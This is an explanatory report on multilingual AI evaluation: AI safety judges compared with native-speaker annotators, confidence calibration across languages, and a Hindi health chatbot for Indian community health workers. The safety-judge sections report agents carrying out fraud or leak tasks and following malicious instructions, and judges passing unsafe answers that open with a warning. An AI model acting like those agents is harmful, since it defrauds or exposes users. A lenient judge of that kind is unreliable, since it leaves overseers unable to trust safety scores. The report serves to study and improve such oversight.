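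The judge raised no false alarms, since the annotators had also rejected every answer it rejected. It also ranked the two models in the same order as the annotators, finding 10 percent of one model's answers unacceptable and 3 percent of the other's, while the annotators found 20 and 8 percent unacceptable.

The Japanese team calls the judge promising as a screening tool, which is reasonable if people also check some of the answers it accepts. Reviewers who read only the 52 answers it rejected would miss the 59 bad answers it accepted. If they also read a random 100 of the accepted answers, they would find about eight bad ones, enough to show that the judge was too lenient.

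### Why annotators overruled the judge

The judge and the annotators disagreed most often because the judge accepted harmful answers that began with a warning. For example, a user asked about running a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The model explained the practical requirements and recommended a lawyer. The judge called this factual and noted the warning, while the annotator thought the tone and detail seemed to endorse the test. The problem had little to do with language and also occurred in English, where privacy questions caused the most disagreement. A stricter rubric might remove many of these errors without improving the judge's knowledge of the languages.

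Other errors depended on the language. English refusals often began with "I cannot", but Farsi refusals tended to explain before declining, perhaps because an outright refusal can seem impolite. The judge detected Farsi refusals only when they came at the start of an answer. In Japanese, it missed 159 of 376 refusals. A developer who used it to compare refusal rates could easily mistake a model's greater politeness in Farsi or Japanese for less caution.

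Names may also have affected the verdicts. In one test, the models wrote a ballad about a gunslinger who defends his town with illegal ammunition. The judge accepted the English version, in which he was called Caleb, but rejected the Farsi version, in which he had an Afghan name, for implicitly endorsing illegal weapons. This single pair cannot prove bias, since the two texts also differed in other ways.

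Some mistakes required local or factual knowledge to catch. Asked for defence secrets, a model declined in Farsi but recommended sending such information through messaging apps popular with Farsi speakers, and the judge accepted the answer. In Malay, the judge failed to notice when a model referred to a "Bocor" (leak) button that does not exist.

The annotators had trouble with Telugu for a different reason. Many answers were unrelated to the question or made no sense, and the annotators marked them harmless because they contained nothing dangerous. The AI judge and the annotator could therefore both accept an answer that was useless to the person who had asked.

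### Judging AI agents

The institutes then ran a similar exercise on AI agents, models that carry out tasks using tools such as email or a payment system. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with Hindi added and Cantonese and Malay dropped. The tasks tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. The judges read each agent's full record, including its reasoning, tool use and final message, and decided whether the agent had behaved safely.

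This time the institutes used two AI judges, one larger than the other, and kept the judges' verdicts on a separate sheet to avoid influencing the annotators. The larger judge disagreed with the annotators on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller on 23 to 41 percent. *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute, puts the averages at about 23 and 28 percent. It concludes that AI judges "cannot currently reliably replace human evaluators" for such records, though they may give a rough indication.

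The higher rates do not prove that AI judges are worse at assessing agents than at assessing chatbots, because the tasks and models also changed. Hiding the judges' verdicts from annotators may also account for some of the increase.

The national teams' own figures show where the judges did best:

| Language | Fraud, larger judge | Fraud, smaller judge | Leaks, larger judge | Leaks, smaller judge |
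|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 10% | 14% | 20% | 34% |
| Korean | 9% | 16% | 25% | 28% |
| English | 12% | 16% | 20% | 34% |
| Hindi | 27% | 44% | 25% | 52% |
| Kiswahili | 30% | 38% | 45% | 45% |
| Mandarin | 34% | 45% | 52% | 65% |

The judges agreed with people about as well in French and Korean as in English, but much less in Hindi and Kiswahili. The Telugu team reports disagreement of 35 to 40 percent. Several figures in the table are above the overall ranges that Seah and colleagues give, perhaps because the teams treated unclear cases differently. Those ranges leave out tasks that the annotators could not assess.

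Both AI judges were stricter than the annotators in Mandarin but more lenient in most other languages. A lack of training text does not easily explain the Mandarin result.

The judges' leniency also varied with the type of task, so their errors could cancel out in an average. In the Japanese results, one judge passed 58 percent of an agent's runs when the user asked for something harmful, while the annotators passed 44 percent. When the request was innocent but the agent came across a malicious instruction, the judge passed 29 percent and the annotators 58 percent. Over all the tasks, including entirely harmless ones, the pass rates were roughly 55 percent for the judge and 52 percent for the annotators, so a developer comparing only those totals would think the judge was very accurate.

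The Telugu team also found a case where the language alone seems to have changed the verdict. An agent carried out a malicious request in both English and Telugu, and the annotators failed the agent both times. The smaller judge, which officially supports only English, failed it in English but passed it in Telugu. If the judge does this regularly, it will systematically miss unsafe behavior in Telugu, and a developer who cannot read Telugu will see only a good safety score.

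### The same answer in many languages

Telugu speakers are the best people to check an AI judge's verdicts on Telugu answers. A developer without Telugu speakers can still test whether the judge is consistent by giving it the same answer in several languages and seeing whether the verdict changes.

Fu and Liu did this with five models and 25 languages. The answers came from existing datasets for question answering, mathematics, translation, summaries and dialogue. They measured consistency with *Fleiss' kappa*, a statistic for agreement among several raters that corrects for chance. They treated each language as a separate rater, so the kappa shows how well a judge agreed with itself across languages, not how well it agreed with people. The formula is

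κ = (P − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

where P is the share of pairs of verdicts that match and P_e is the share that would match by chance, given how common each verdict is. If p is the overall share of "correct" verdicts, then P_e = p² + (1 − p)². Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

In the Japanese counts above, the judge and annotators agreed on 92.6 percent of answers, but because both accepted most of them, they would have agreed on 81.7 percent by chance. Correcting for chance agreement gives a kappa of (0.926 − 0.817)/(1 − 0.817) = 0.60.

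Fu and Liu report an average kappa of about 0.3. The figures in their main table are lower, averaging 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5. Verdicts in European languages such as Spanish and German were the most consistent with those in English. On mathematics, Llama 3.3's verdicts in Telugu had almost no relation to its verdicts in English, with a kappa of 0.002.

A kappa of 0.3 can occur even when nearly all verdicts match. On questions about a passage, where every answer in the test was correct, the model Aya Expanse called 97 percent of the answers correct and had a kappa of 0.30. Chance alone would make 94 percent of its verdicts match across languages, so a kappa of 0.30 means that about 96 percent did. But its few errors depended heavily on the language. When Aya wrongly rejected an answer in one language, it rejected the same answer in another language only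 about a third of the time.

The test contained no wrong answers, so it could not show whether a judge would catch one. A judge that called every answer correct would have had perfect accuracy and never changed its verdict. This gap is serious because the usual fault in the joint exercises was leniency. Inconsistent verdicts can show that a judge is unreliable, but an unreliable judge can still pass a consistency test.

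### Good grammar in the wrong language

An AI judge that agrees with native speakers on one quality may fail on another. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (Arabov and Khaybullina, 2026) compared how AI judges and native speakers rated text that language models had written in Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia.

The judges' scores for grammar and coherence correlated with the speakers' scores at 0.33 to 0.46. For language correctness, meaning whether the text was proper Bashkir, the correlation was only 0.16. If the two sets of scores were unrelated, a correlation that strong would occur by chance about one time in nine.

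One possible explanation is that a judge with little knowledge of Bashkir gives credit for tidy sentences that contain Russian words or forms from a related language such as Tatar. A Bashkir speaker would notice these at once. Similarly, the models in the first joint exercise often answered Cantonese prompts in Mandarin, and language filters have put Serbian text into Bosnian collections.

The evidence is thin, however, because the reported significance level implies only about 100 rated texts, which leaves a margin of error of roughly 0.2 either way. The true correlation for language correctness could be close to the lowest of the others. Even the correlations for grammar and coherence are modest. For comparison, two speakers' ratings of translations into African languages correlated at 0.48 to 0.78. Arabov and Khaybullina conclude that evaluation by native speakers is still necessary.

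### Judges that nobody checked

Researchers often skip this kind of comparison. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (Doğruöz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 33 papers that used AI judges in several languages or in a low-resource one. Eight never compared the judge with people or any other reference, and two more tested only its consistency. The other 23 made a comparison in at least one language, sometimes only in English.

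Mendonca and colleagues built an AI judge to rate dialogue in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but compared it with human ratings only in English. This was convenient because the English ratings already existed, but English was also the language in which the judge was least likely to need checking.

Three of the eight unchecked judges worked in low-resource languages. Duwal and colleagues used GPT-4o as the only judge of Nepali text and justified this by citing earlier work on GPT-4o's language coverage. Thakur and colleagues had a judge compare answers in 18 languages, including Telugu and Yorùbá, and treated its preferences as correct. Okewunmi and colleagues used three judges for answers in Yorùbá, but no Yorùbá speaker reviewed the results.

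The studies that did check give little reason to assume that AI judges are safe to rely on. The survey cites Watts and colleagues, who found that AI judges agreed with people less in Bengali and Odia, two Indian languages. Hada and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to give high scores when people disagreed, especially in low-resource languages and those not written in the Latin alphabet.

If an AI judge overrates a model's Nepali responses, a developer may choose that model because of its Nepali score, and later researchers may cite the paper that reported the score as evidence that the judge works. The survey recommends having people evaluate at least a small sample in the target language and reporting how uncertain the results are. It also recommends keeping older measures such as chrF, because they can catch text in the wrong variety of a language.

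### Newer models, better prompts and several judges

The case for AI judges is fairly strong in English. When Zheng and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, leading models agreed with human judgements over 80 percent of the time, according to the survey. Judges have improved since then, at least for translation. In the WMT26 contest, a prompted Gemini 3.6 Flash matched human ratings far better than an older trained scorer did.

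Stronger models also tend to do better across languages. In the tests by Fu and Liu, GPT-4o's average kappa for yes-or-no verdicts was 0.34, twice that of the older GPT-3.5. In the agent exercise, the larger judge was closer to the annotators than the smaller one. But neither size nor multilingual training guarantees consistency. On translation, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters was more consistent than one with 72 billion, and Aya Expanse, which was trained for many languages, was no more consistent than competing models.

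All of these judges except Gemini 3.6 Flash date from 2025 or earlier. Today's best models would probably miss fewer responses that give a warning and then harmful content, and they are better at Telugu. Only a new comparison with native speakers can establish how much better they are in Telugu or Kiswahili.

Better prompts cost less than better models. On questions about a passage, asking GPT-4o to explain its grades raised its kappa from 0.25 to 0.32. Detailed scoring rules did not reliably help.

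But a prompt that improves one judge may harm another. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, tried nine ways of prompting four judges in 27 languages. Writing the instructions in the language of the answer instead of English raised the average score Gemma 3 gave the same texts by 0.83 points on a five-point scale and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. The largest drop for any language was 2.16 points, in Yorùbá. Across the study, the choice of judge explained about seven times as much of the variation in scores as the choice of prompt.

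Mehrabi and colleagues also compared the judges with human ratings of translations and summaries. The best approach gave the judge the role of an expert evaluator and reached a correlation of 0.483 with the human ratings. That is near the bottom of the range found between two speakers rating translations into African languages.

Another remedy is to take a majority vote of several judges. Fu and Liu did this with Llama, Qwen and Aya. The vote was more consistent than the worst of the three in eight of ten comparisons, so it is a sensible precaution for someone who doesn't know which judge to trust. But it was more consistent than the best of the three in only two comparisons.

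Voting works well when the judges make different mistakes. If all three accept any answer that opens with a warning, they will unanimously pass unsafe answers that open with one. The two judges in the agent exercise were both lenient in most languages, so combining them would have removed little of that error. Fu and Liu measured only whether the vote was consistent across languages, not whether it was closer to native speakers' judgments.

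### How far speakers disagree among themselves

All of these comparisons treat the human verdict as correct, but people also disagree with each other, and a discrepancy rate does not show whether the annotator or the judge was wrong. If an annotator and a judge each make random errors on 5 percent of answers, they will disagree on 9.5 percent (2 × 0.05 × 0.95), which is close to the rate for Mandarin in the first exercise.

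The Korean team's four reviewers often disagreed. Some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again, sometimes partly because of the AI judge's reasoning. Since many answers were borderline, the team suggested using several grades instead of just acceptable and unacceptable.

Annotators in different countries could also apply the same rules differently. The English and French answers to a question about how a rogue agent might disable copyright protection had similar content, but the English annotator thought the answer was too vague to act on, while the French annotator thought it was detailed enough to be harmful. Local law also matters. A prompt asking for the text of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was meant to test respect for copyright, but the copyright had expired in Canada, where the Cantonese annotator worked.

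Vij and colleagues do not report how often annotators agreed in any language. Farsi and Telugu each had a single annotator, as did every language in the recheck of the FLORES+ translations. Without a second annotator, nobody can tell whether a 15 percent discrepancy in Telugu is larger than the disagreement between two Telugu speakers would be.

Random human error is unlikely to explain the Japanese results. In all 59 disagreements about acceptability, the annotators rejected an answer that the judge accepted. Careless annotators should also have accepted some answers that the judge rejected. Either the judge missed harmful content or the annotators applied a stricter standard. If the standards differed, the institutes could reduce the disagreement by agreeing on one and writing it into the judge's prompt.

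The agent exercise produced the same kind of dispute when some agents began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question. The annotators failed these agents for starting the task, while some judges passed them because they had not finished it. Both verdicts are defensible, so an institute has to choose one before it can count the other as a mistake.

The discrepancy rates would be much easier to interpret if a second person also judged a sample of the answers. When researchers did this for translations into African languages, the raters in three languages agreed too little for a fair test of any scorer. An institute that finds similarly low agreement in a safety test should settle what its annotators mean by "acceptable" before attributing the discrepancies to the AI judge.

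## Asking a model how sure it is, in different languages

Someone at home who asks a chatbot a question in Yorùbá has no annotator to check the answer. But the model can estimate how likely its answer is to be right. If these estimates were reliable in every language, users would need much less help from outside checkers.

### Four sources of confidence

The simplest way to get an estimate of a model's confidence is to ask for one. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) told models to answer a multiple-choice question with a letter and a percentage. The percentage is the model's *stated confidence*. It is generated text, like the letter, and the models favoured multiples of five. A developer can also ask for a phrase such as "I'm fairly sure".

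A language model writes by giving a probability to each possible next word or part of a word, and these probabilities are a second source. Suppose a model gives 0.60 to the letter A, 0.10 to B, and 0.05 each to C and D. Its confidence in A is 0.60/0.80, or 75 percent. For a longer answer made of N parts, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MlingConf*, used the geometric mean:

confidence = (p_1 × p_2 × … × p_N)^(1/N)

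This mostly measures how predictable the wording is, and a false sentence can be very predictable. Many commercial services also hide the probabilities.

The third source of a confidence estimate is agreement among repeated answers. A developer asks the same question ten times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and counts how many answers match the most common one. If seven match, the confidence is 70 percent. This takes roughly ten times as much computation as asking once.

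The fourth signal is refusal, a reply of "I don't know" instead of an answer. Developers can also create refusals by setting a threshold for any of the other three measures and withholding answers that fall below it or passing them to a person. All four signals come from the model that answered, unlike the scores that separate models give to translations.

### Calibration error in ten answers

Suppose a model gives ten answers. It puts 90 percent confidence on five of them and gets four right. It puts 60 percent on the other five and gets two right. The model is overconfident by 10 points in the first group and 20 in the second. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) averages the gaps, weighted by group size:

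ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total number of answers. Perfect calibration gives zero, and the example gives 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15, or 15 percent.

A model can have a low ECE even when its confidence is not useful. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) gives the example of a model that is right 30 percent of the time and reports 30 percent confidence in every answer. Its ECE is close to zero, but a user cannot tell from its confidence which answers to trust.

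Researchers therefore also measure how well confidence ranks answers. *AUROC* is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. The ten answers form 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs and the two tie in 10, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71.

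A developer could relabel every 90 percent as 80 and every 60 percent as 40. The ECE would fall to zero, but the AUROC would still be 0.71, because the answers would stay in the same order.

### The same questions in other languages

For MlingConf, Xue and colleagues had GPT-4 translate English questions on trivia, mathematics, common sense and science into Chinese, Japanese, French and Thai. They discarded questions whose versions differed in meaning. Averaged over subjects and ways of measuring confidence, GPT-3.5's expected calibration error (ECE) was 23 percent in English, about 30 percent in Chinese, Japanese and French, and 41 percent in Thai. Llama 3.1's ECE was about 23 percent in English and French, and about 34 percent in Chinese, Japanese and Thai.

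GPT-3.5's AUROC varied little across the five languages, from 0.68 to 0.71. This means its confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well in each language, although the scores were less accurate outside English. However, none of the five is a low-resource language.

In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested eight families of models on human-translated questions, covering more than 100 languages in all. The table gives some of their results for two models on four-option exam questions, with confidence measured from the models' word probabilities.

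| Model and language | Right answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, English | 61% | 5% | 0.80 |
| Llama 3, Hindi | 40% | 28% | 0.62 |
| Llama 3, Swahili | 32% | 24% | 0.61 |
| Llama 3, Yorùbá | 27% | 8% | 0.58 |
| Aya, English | 57% | 21% | 0.75 |
| Aya, Hindi | 42% | 30% | 0.70 |
| Aya, Swahili | 31% | 32% | 0.58 |
| Aya, Yorùbá | 26% | 30% | 0.61 |

Llama 3 did little better in Yorùbá than guessing, which would get 25 percent right. Its ECE was only 8 percent because its average confidence was also low (at most 36 percent) and so roughly matched its accuracy. Aya was no more accurate in Yorùbá, but its confidence was much further from its accuracy. Zhou and colleagues found that Aya was overconfident in every language, including English, whereas Llama 3 tended to be underconfident outside English. A user therefore can't correct for the language by always subtracting, say,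 20 points from a model's confidence.

Instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, may cause part of the overconfidence. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tuned a small Gemma 2 model on an instruction dataset. Across 42 languages, its average accuracy rose from 33 to 37 percent, but its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 5 to 32 percent. In Yorùbá, which was not in the tuning data, tuning raised models' confidence without making them more accurate.

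### Sixteen African languages

Grimbly compared English with 16 African languages on 500 professionally translated exam questions. Averaged over seven models, the AUROC of word probabilities was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. Stated confidence did worse, at 0.71 and 0.54, and its ECE in the African languages was 56 percent. Grimbly also cites an earlier finding by Feng and colleagues that stated confidence in low-resource languages can be nearly the same for every answer.

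To show what this costs a user, Grimbly had each model answer its most confident questions first and stop before its error rate exceeded its overall error rate in English:

coverage = largest share of questions answered with error rate ≤ English error rate

On average, the models could answer only 7.6 percent of the African-language questions this way, or about 38 out of 500. If their confidence had ranked the same answers perfectly, they could have answered 50.8 percent. Low accuracy and poor ranking each account for about half of the shortfall from 100 percent.

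Users get unreliable confidence estimates in these languages, but it is unclear whether the models' confidence is itself worse or the questions are just harder for them. In English too, confidence is poor at separating right answers from wrong ones on hard questions, with an AUROC of only 0.54 on the hardest tenth. When Grimbly compared questions that were equally hard in English, between 54 and 91 percent of the gap remained, depending on the method, but the models were still less accurate in the African languages.

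These models are small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and most are not recent. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 leading open-weight decision models, which choose from a list of options and give each a probability. In Swahili, accuracy was 7.3 points lower than in English but confidence only 3.9 points lower. In Tamil, the drops were 7.8 and 5.0 points. A confidence threshold that made accepted answers 95 percent accurate in English made them 90.6 percent accurate in Swahili and 90.0 percent in Tamil. These results are much better than Grimbly's, though the tasks were also different.

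The true gap is probably larger, because a language model translated about a fifth of the non-English questions, and the models scored higher on machine translations than on human ones. On a Tamil reading test, their accuracy was 15.3 points below their English accuracy with human translations, but only 6.2 points below with machine translations. A developer who tests a model on machine-translated questions could therefore overestimate its performance in the languages that most need checking.

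A model can also be too cautious. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sent short requests in 51 languages to three commercial services and accepted only answers with at least 90 percent confidence. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna correctly understood a request for the time in English, Swahili and Javanese, but its confidence was 98 percent in English, 52 percent in Swahili and 30 percent in Javanese. Overall, 59 percent of its answers to English requests passed the threshold, compared with 36 percent in Swahili and 27 percent in Javanese. Few of the accepted answers were wrong (at most 8.2 percent in any language and service), but the threshold often rejected correct answers to Javanese requests.

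### How often models guess

Users would not need a confidence figure from a model that refused to answer whenever it would otherwise be wrong. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* tests how close models come to this, using 6,000 factual questions in six domains. The 2025 paper that introduced the test defines the "hallucination rate" as how often a model guesses incorrectly when it does not know the answer.

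Suppose two models each answer 50 out of 100 questions correctly. The first has a hallucination rate of 60 percent, so it answers 30 of the other 50 wrongly and declines to answer 20, and more than a third of the answers it gives are wrong. The second has a rate of 10 percent, so it answers only five wrongly, and one in eleven of its answers is wrong. If real models differ this much, the choice of model matters a great deal to someone who cannot check the answers. When Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

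Artificial Analysis describes the questions by subject, not by language. A model that seldom guesses on these questions may guess much more often when asked in Swahili.

Leading models differ in how reliable their stated confidence is. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant (2026) asked 15 of them 200 questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several did worse than a baseline that guesses at random and reports its true chance of being right. In *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment* (2026), models rated how hard texts were to read and gave their confidence on a scale from 1 to 9. Their stated confidence was rarely below 7, even on Greek textbooks, whose difficulty they rated inaccurately.

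### Wrong ten times out of ten

Agreement is appealing because it works with any chatbot. But counting matching words would treat "fifty milligrams" and "50 mg" as a disagreement. *Semantic entropy*, which Kuhn and colleagues proposed in 2023, avoids this by grouping answers that mean the same thing. If p_c is the share of answers with meaning c,

semantic entropy = −Σ p_c × ln(p_c)

If ten answers split evenly among five meanings, the result is ln 5, or about 1.6. If all ten mean the same thing, it is zero, which indicates complete certainty. In 2024 Farquhar and colleagues used the method to detect confabulations, false answers that change arbitrarily from one run to the next.

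Measuring entropy across repeated runs cannot detect a systematic error, such as the leaflet's 50 micrograms becoming 50 milligrams every time. The entropy is then zero, just as it would be for ten correct translations, and more runs do not help.

Grimbly's results suggest that this is common in African languages. For the three models tested with both 10 and 40 repetitions, even the answers on which the repetitions agreed most were wrong more often than the same model's answers in English. However, the models had to reply with a single letter and no reasoning, and longer answers might disagree more.

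Word probabilities have the same weakness. If a model has learned a false fact from its training text, it may give the false answer a high probability every time.

### What people make of a model's confidence

Most users never see a probability that an answer is right, so they have to judge from the wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well 301 native English speakers in the United States could do this. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The exam questions were too specialised for most participants to answer alone.

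With the models' usual explanations, participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.59 to 0.60). The models' own probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions, so they contained useful information about errors that the explanations did not convey. Participants also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy on the exam questions.

Steyvers and colleagues then varied the explanations. Participants trusted an answer least if it began with "I am not sure", more if it began with "I am somewhat sure", and most if it began with "I am sure". Longer explanations also increased their trust but did not help them spot errors. The AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when participants saw only the answer and the statement of confidence. People who know nothing about a subject may take a long answer as a sign of knowledge, much as readers take fluency as a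 sign of adequacy.

The gap narrowed when the wording matched the model's probability, so that unsure answers began with "I am not sure". Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the two happened to match, rather than running a new experiment. Participants' own answers to the exam questions did not become more accurate, because knowing that the model's answer was doubtful did not help them find a better one.

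Equivalent phrases may also convey different levels of confidence in different languages. Terranova and colleagues had native speakers of seven languages estimate how sure a model seemed from phrases that another model had written in their language. Italian and Hindi speakers read the least confident phrases as more confident than speakers of the other five languages did. Japanese speakers gave lower estimates for the most confident phrases. Each language had only seven to ten reliable annotators, and the phrases were not exact translations of each other. Still, a developer who tests "I am fairly sure" on English speakers should not assume that its Japanese equivalent conveys the same confidence.

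### Recalibrating and asking in English

The most direct remedy is to correct the confidence figures separately for each language. Grimbly fitted a curve that converts each model's raw confidence into its observed accuracy. This reduced the average ECE in the African languages from 43 to about 5 percent. But the share of questions the models could answer at their English error rate stayed at about 7.5 percent. The curve did not change the order of the answers by confidence, so, as in the ten-answer example, the corrected figures were no more useful for picking out the wrong answers.

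Accurate confidence figures are still useful. It is much better for a user to see 35 percent on almost every answer, and learn not to rely on the model in that language, than to see 80 percent.

Du and colleagues instead chose a new threshold for each language, using up to 500 questions with known answers. With all 500, accuracy among accepted answers returned to 94.9 percent. But holding accuracy at 95 percent meant accepting only 60 percent of answers in Tamil, compared with 85 percent in English. Someone also has to supply the questions and answers in each language, though translating an existing test is easier than finding reviewers for every conversation.

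Other remedies change the model or how developers interpret its confidence. Huang and colleagues used *label smoothing*, which trains a model to give the correct next word slightly less than 100 percent probability. This reduced the small Gemma model's ECE from 32 to 4 percent, with almost no loss of accuracy.

Zhou and colleagues measured confidence earlier in the model's processing. A model like Llama 3 passes text through 32 layers in turn, and for most languages other than English, some layers shortly before the last gave better-calibrated confidence than the last one did. Averaging the confidence from the best layers for each language cut Llama 3's ECE from 22 to 6 percent. It also improved the ranking, raising Llama 3's AUROC from 0.64 to 0.73, though Aya's AUROC hardly changed. The method requires access to the model's internal calculations, which users of a commercial chatbot do not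 have.

Users can try asking in English or having software translate their questions. In Grimbly's tests, machine translation into English raised accuracy by 9 percentage points and AUROC by 0.06. At equal difficulty, translation closed about a quarter of the gap with English. For Yao and colleagues' short requests, it nearly closed the gap at the 90 percent threshold, leaving English ahead by 0.8 to 1.4 points.

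But the translation is one more output that nobody checks. If the software turns micrograms into milligrams in a patient's question, the model may answer the mistranslated question correctly and with high confidence, because its confidence cannot reflect a mistake made before it received the text.

English is also not always the best language to ask in. For questions about a particular country's culture, history or geography, Xue and colleagues had Llama 3.1 identify the relevant language and then answer in it. Accuracy was 79.5 percent, compared with 77.7 percent for the best single language, and the ECE fell from 12.2 to 10.3 percent. Both gains are small, and the test again included no low-resource language.

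### The case for using self-reports anyway

Self-reports cost little and are immediate, and users can get them at home at any hour, in languages for which no reviewer is available. As with translation scores, even a poor ranking can help the few available reviewers decide what to read. If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, a reviewer who reads 200 at random will find about 20 of the errors. If confidence scores follow bell curves, reading the 200 least confident answers will find about 30 errors at an AUROC of 0.60, which is Grimbly's figure for African languages, and about 61 at 0.82, the figure for English.

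Finding 30 errors instead of 20 is worthwhile when the scores take almost no effort to get. Letting the other 800 answers go out unread because of their high scores is much harder to justify, since they would include 70 of the 100 wrong answers. It makes sense to seek help with low-scoring answers, but in a low-resource language a high score is weak evidence that an answer is right.

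## A health chatbot for community health workers in India

India has nearly a million ASHAs (Accredited Social Health Activists), women who give basic health care in their own villages after three or four weeks of initial training. Each looks after about 1,000 people. Her supervisor is an auxiliary nurse-midwife with 18 months of training, who covers several villages and is often hard to reach. ASHABot is a WhatsApp chatbot that answers ASHAs' questions in Hindi and passes those it cannot answer to the nurse-midwives. Whether a nurse-midwife sees a question therefore depends on whether the model responds "I don't know."

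Researchers at Microsoft and the Indian non-profit Khushi Baby built the bot on GPT-4. *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Meena and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 20 ASHAs and 15 nurse-midwives in the state of Rajasthan. None of the 18 ASHAs interviewed listed English among her languages. Three had less than a tenth-grade education, nine had finished twelfth grade and six had degrees, so the trial is better evidence about novices than about people who cannot read.

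### From a voice message to an answer

One ASHA asked in a voice message about a newborn's slow breathing. Her question went through these steps:

1. Speech recognition turned the recording into Hindi text. It mistook *saans* (breath) for *saas* (mother-in-law), so the text asked about a baby's slow mother-in-law.
2. Software translated the text into English. In an earlier pilot, this step had turned the word "ASHA" into "hope", so the developers gave GPT-4 both the Hindi and the English.
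3. The system searched a knowledge base of government guidelines and training manuals that doctors had put together. GPT-4 wrote an answer from what the search found.
4. GPT-4 translated the answer into Hindi, and the ASHA could read it or play it as audio.

In this case GPT-4 recognised the nonsense. Its reply began by suggesting a translation error and went on to discuss slow breathing.

ASHAs can also type a question or tap one that the bot suggests. Of the 1,761 messages in the trial, 1,040 were taps, 470 were voice messages and 251 were typed. Tapping avoids speech recognition errors but limits ASHAs to the questions the bot suggests.

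If the search finds nothing useful, the bot replies that it does not know and forwards the question, with any recording of it, to several nurse-midwives. They can write or speak their answers. Once at least three have sent relevant replies, GPT-4 combines the replies into one answer, following the majority if they conflict, and the system sends it to the ASHA. Doctors on the research team decide whether to add the answer to the knowledge base so that the bot can answer the same question next time.

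The developers wanted several replies because a single nurse-midwife may be wrong. If each is right with probability p and they err independently, the majority of three is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For p = 0.8 this is about 0.90. As with panels of AI judges, the gain disappears if the nurse-midwives share a mistake. One ASHA believed that women should take iron tablets at night after food. The bot recommended taking them in the morning on an empty stomach, which the researchers considered correct, but her nurse-midwife agreed with the ASHA. If that belief is common among nurse-midwives, a vote would endorse it.

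### Nineteen answers from the nurses

Over 107 days, the ASHAs asked 1,612 clinical questions. The bot answered 84 percent of them and forwarded the other 264 to the nurse-midwives, who reached a consensus on only 19. Those answers took an average of 59 hours to reach the ASHAs, and by then most ASHAs had found an answer elsewhere.

The system sent the nurse-midwives 6,915 prompts, or 461 each, and they agreed to answer about a fifth. Nobody paid them for the work, and some thought the questions too basic. Others ignored questions they couldn't answer because they feared colleagues would judge them for not knowing. Some questions were too vague to answer safely, such as a dosing question that left unclear whether the patient was the mother or the baby.

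The delay averaged nearly two and a half days in the trial, but it may have shortened since. Microsoft's *How ASHABot empowers rural India's frontline health workers* describes a later stage, with 869 ASHAs and more than 24,000 messages, and says that the nurses' combined replies arrive "within hours", though it gives no measurements.

Asking for three written answers to each hard question was probably a poor use of the nurse-midwives' time. The ASHAs asked about 15 clinical questions a day, so the 15 nurse-midwives could have checked all the bot's answers by reviewing one each. Approving an answer takes a tap, but writing one takes longer. One nurse-midwife looked up the symptoms of ectopic pregnancy on YouTube but never sent them because she had no time to write a summary. However, having only one nurse-midwife check each answer would have lost the protection of a second opinion.

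### The answers that no nurse saw

The bot's other 1,348 answers went to the ASHAs without requiring a nurse-midwife's approval, though project staff monitored the conversations. A refusal is an imperfect trigger for review because a model can be wrong even when its uncertainty is low.

Before the trial, field workers tested the bot with 374 questions. It declined to answer 75, and the workers judged nine (3 percent) of its 299 answers inaccurate. At that rate, about 40 wrong answers would have reached ASHAs during the trial. The true number could well be higher, since field workers are not doctors. Two doctors on the team scored the accuracy of other test answers at 94 and 85 percent.

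Three of the nine errors came from discrepancies in government-approved documents, for example over a dose. A bot that follows its sources accurately would repeat such an error to every ASHA who asked, with no sign of a problem, because nothing would prompt it to reply "I don't know".

ASHAs were unlikely to catch a wrong answer from the bot. Many began by asking questions they could already answer, or by checking replies with a doctor or a handbook. The answers passed these tests, so the ASHAs checked less. The tests were sensible, but they covered topics the ASHAs knew, and the bot may be less reliable on topics they don't know. The bot's refusals to answer also increased their trust, because the ASHAs took them as a sign that it answered only when it was right. When the bot and a nurse-midwife disagreed, the ASHAs were more inclined to believe the bot, partly because its welcome messages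 mentioned the state health ministry.

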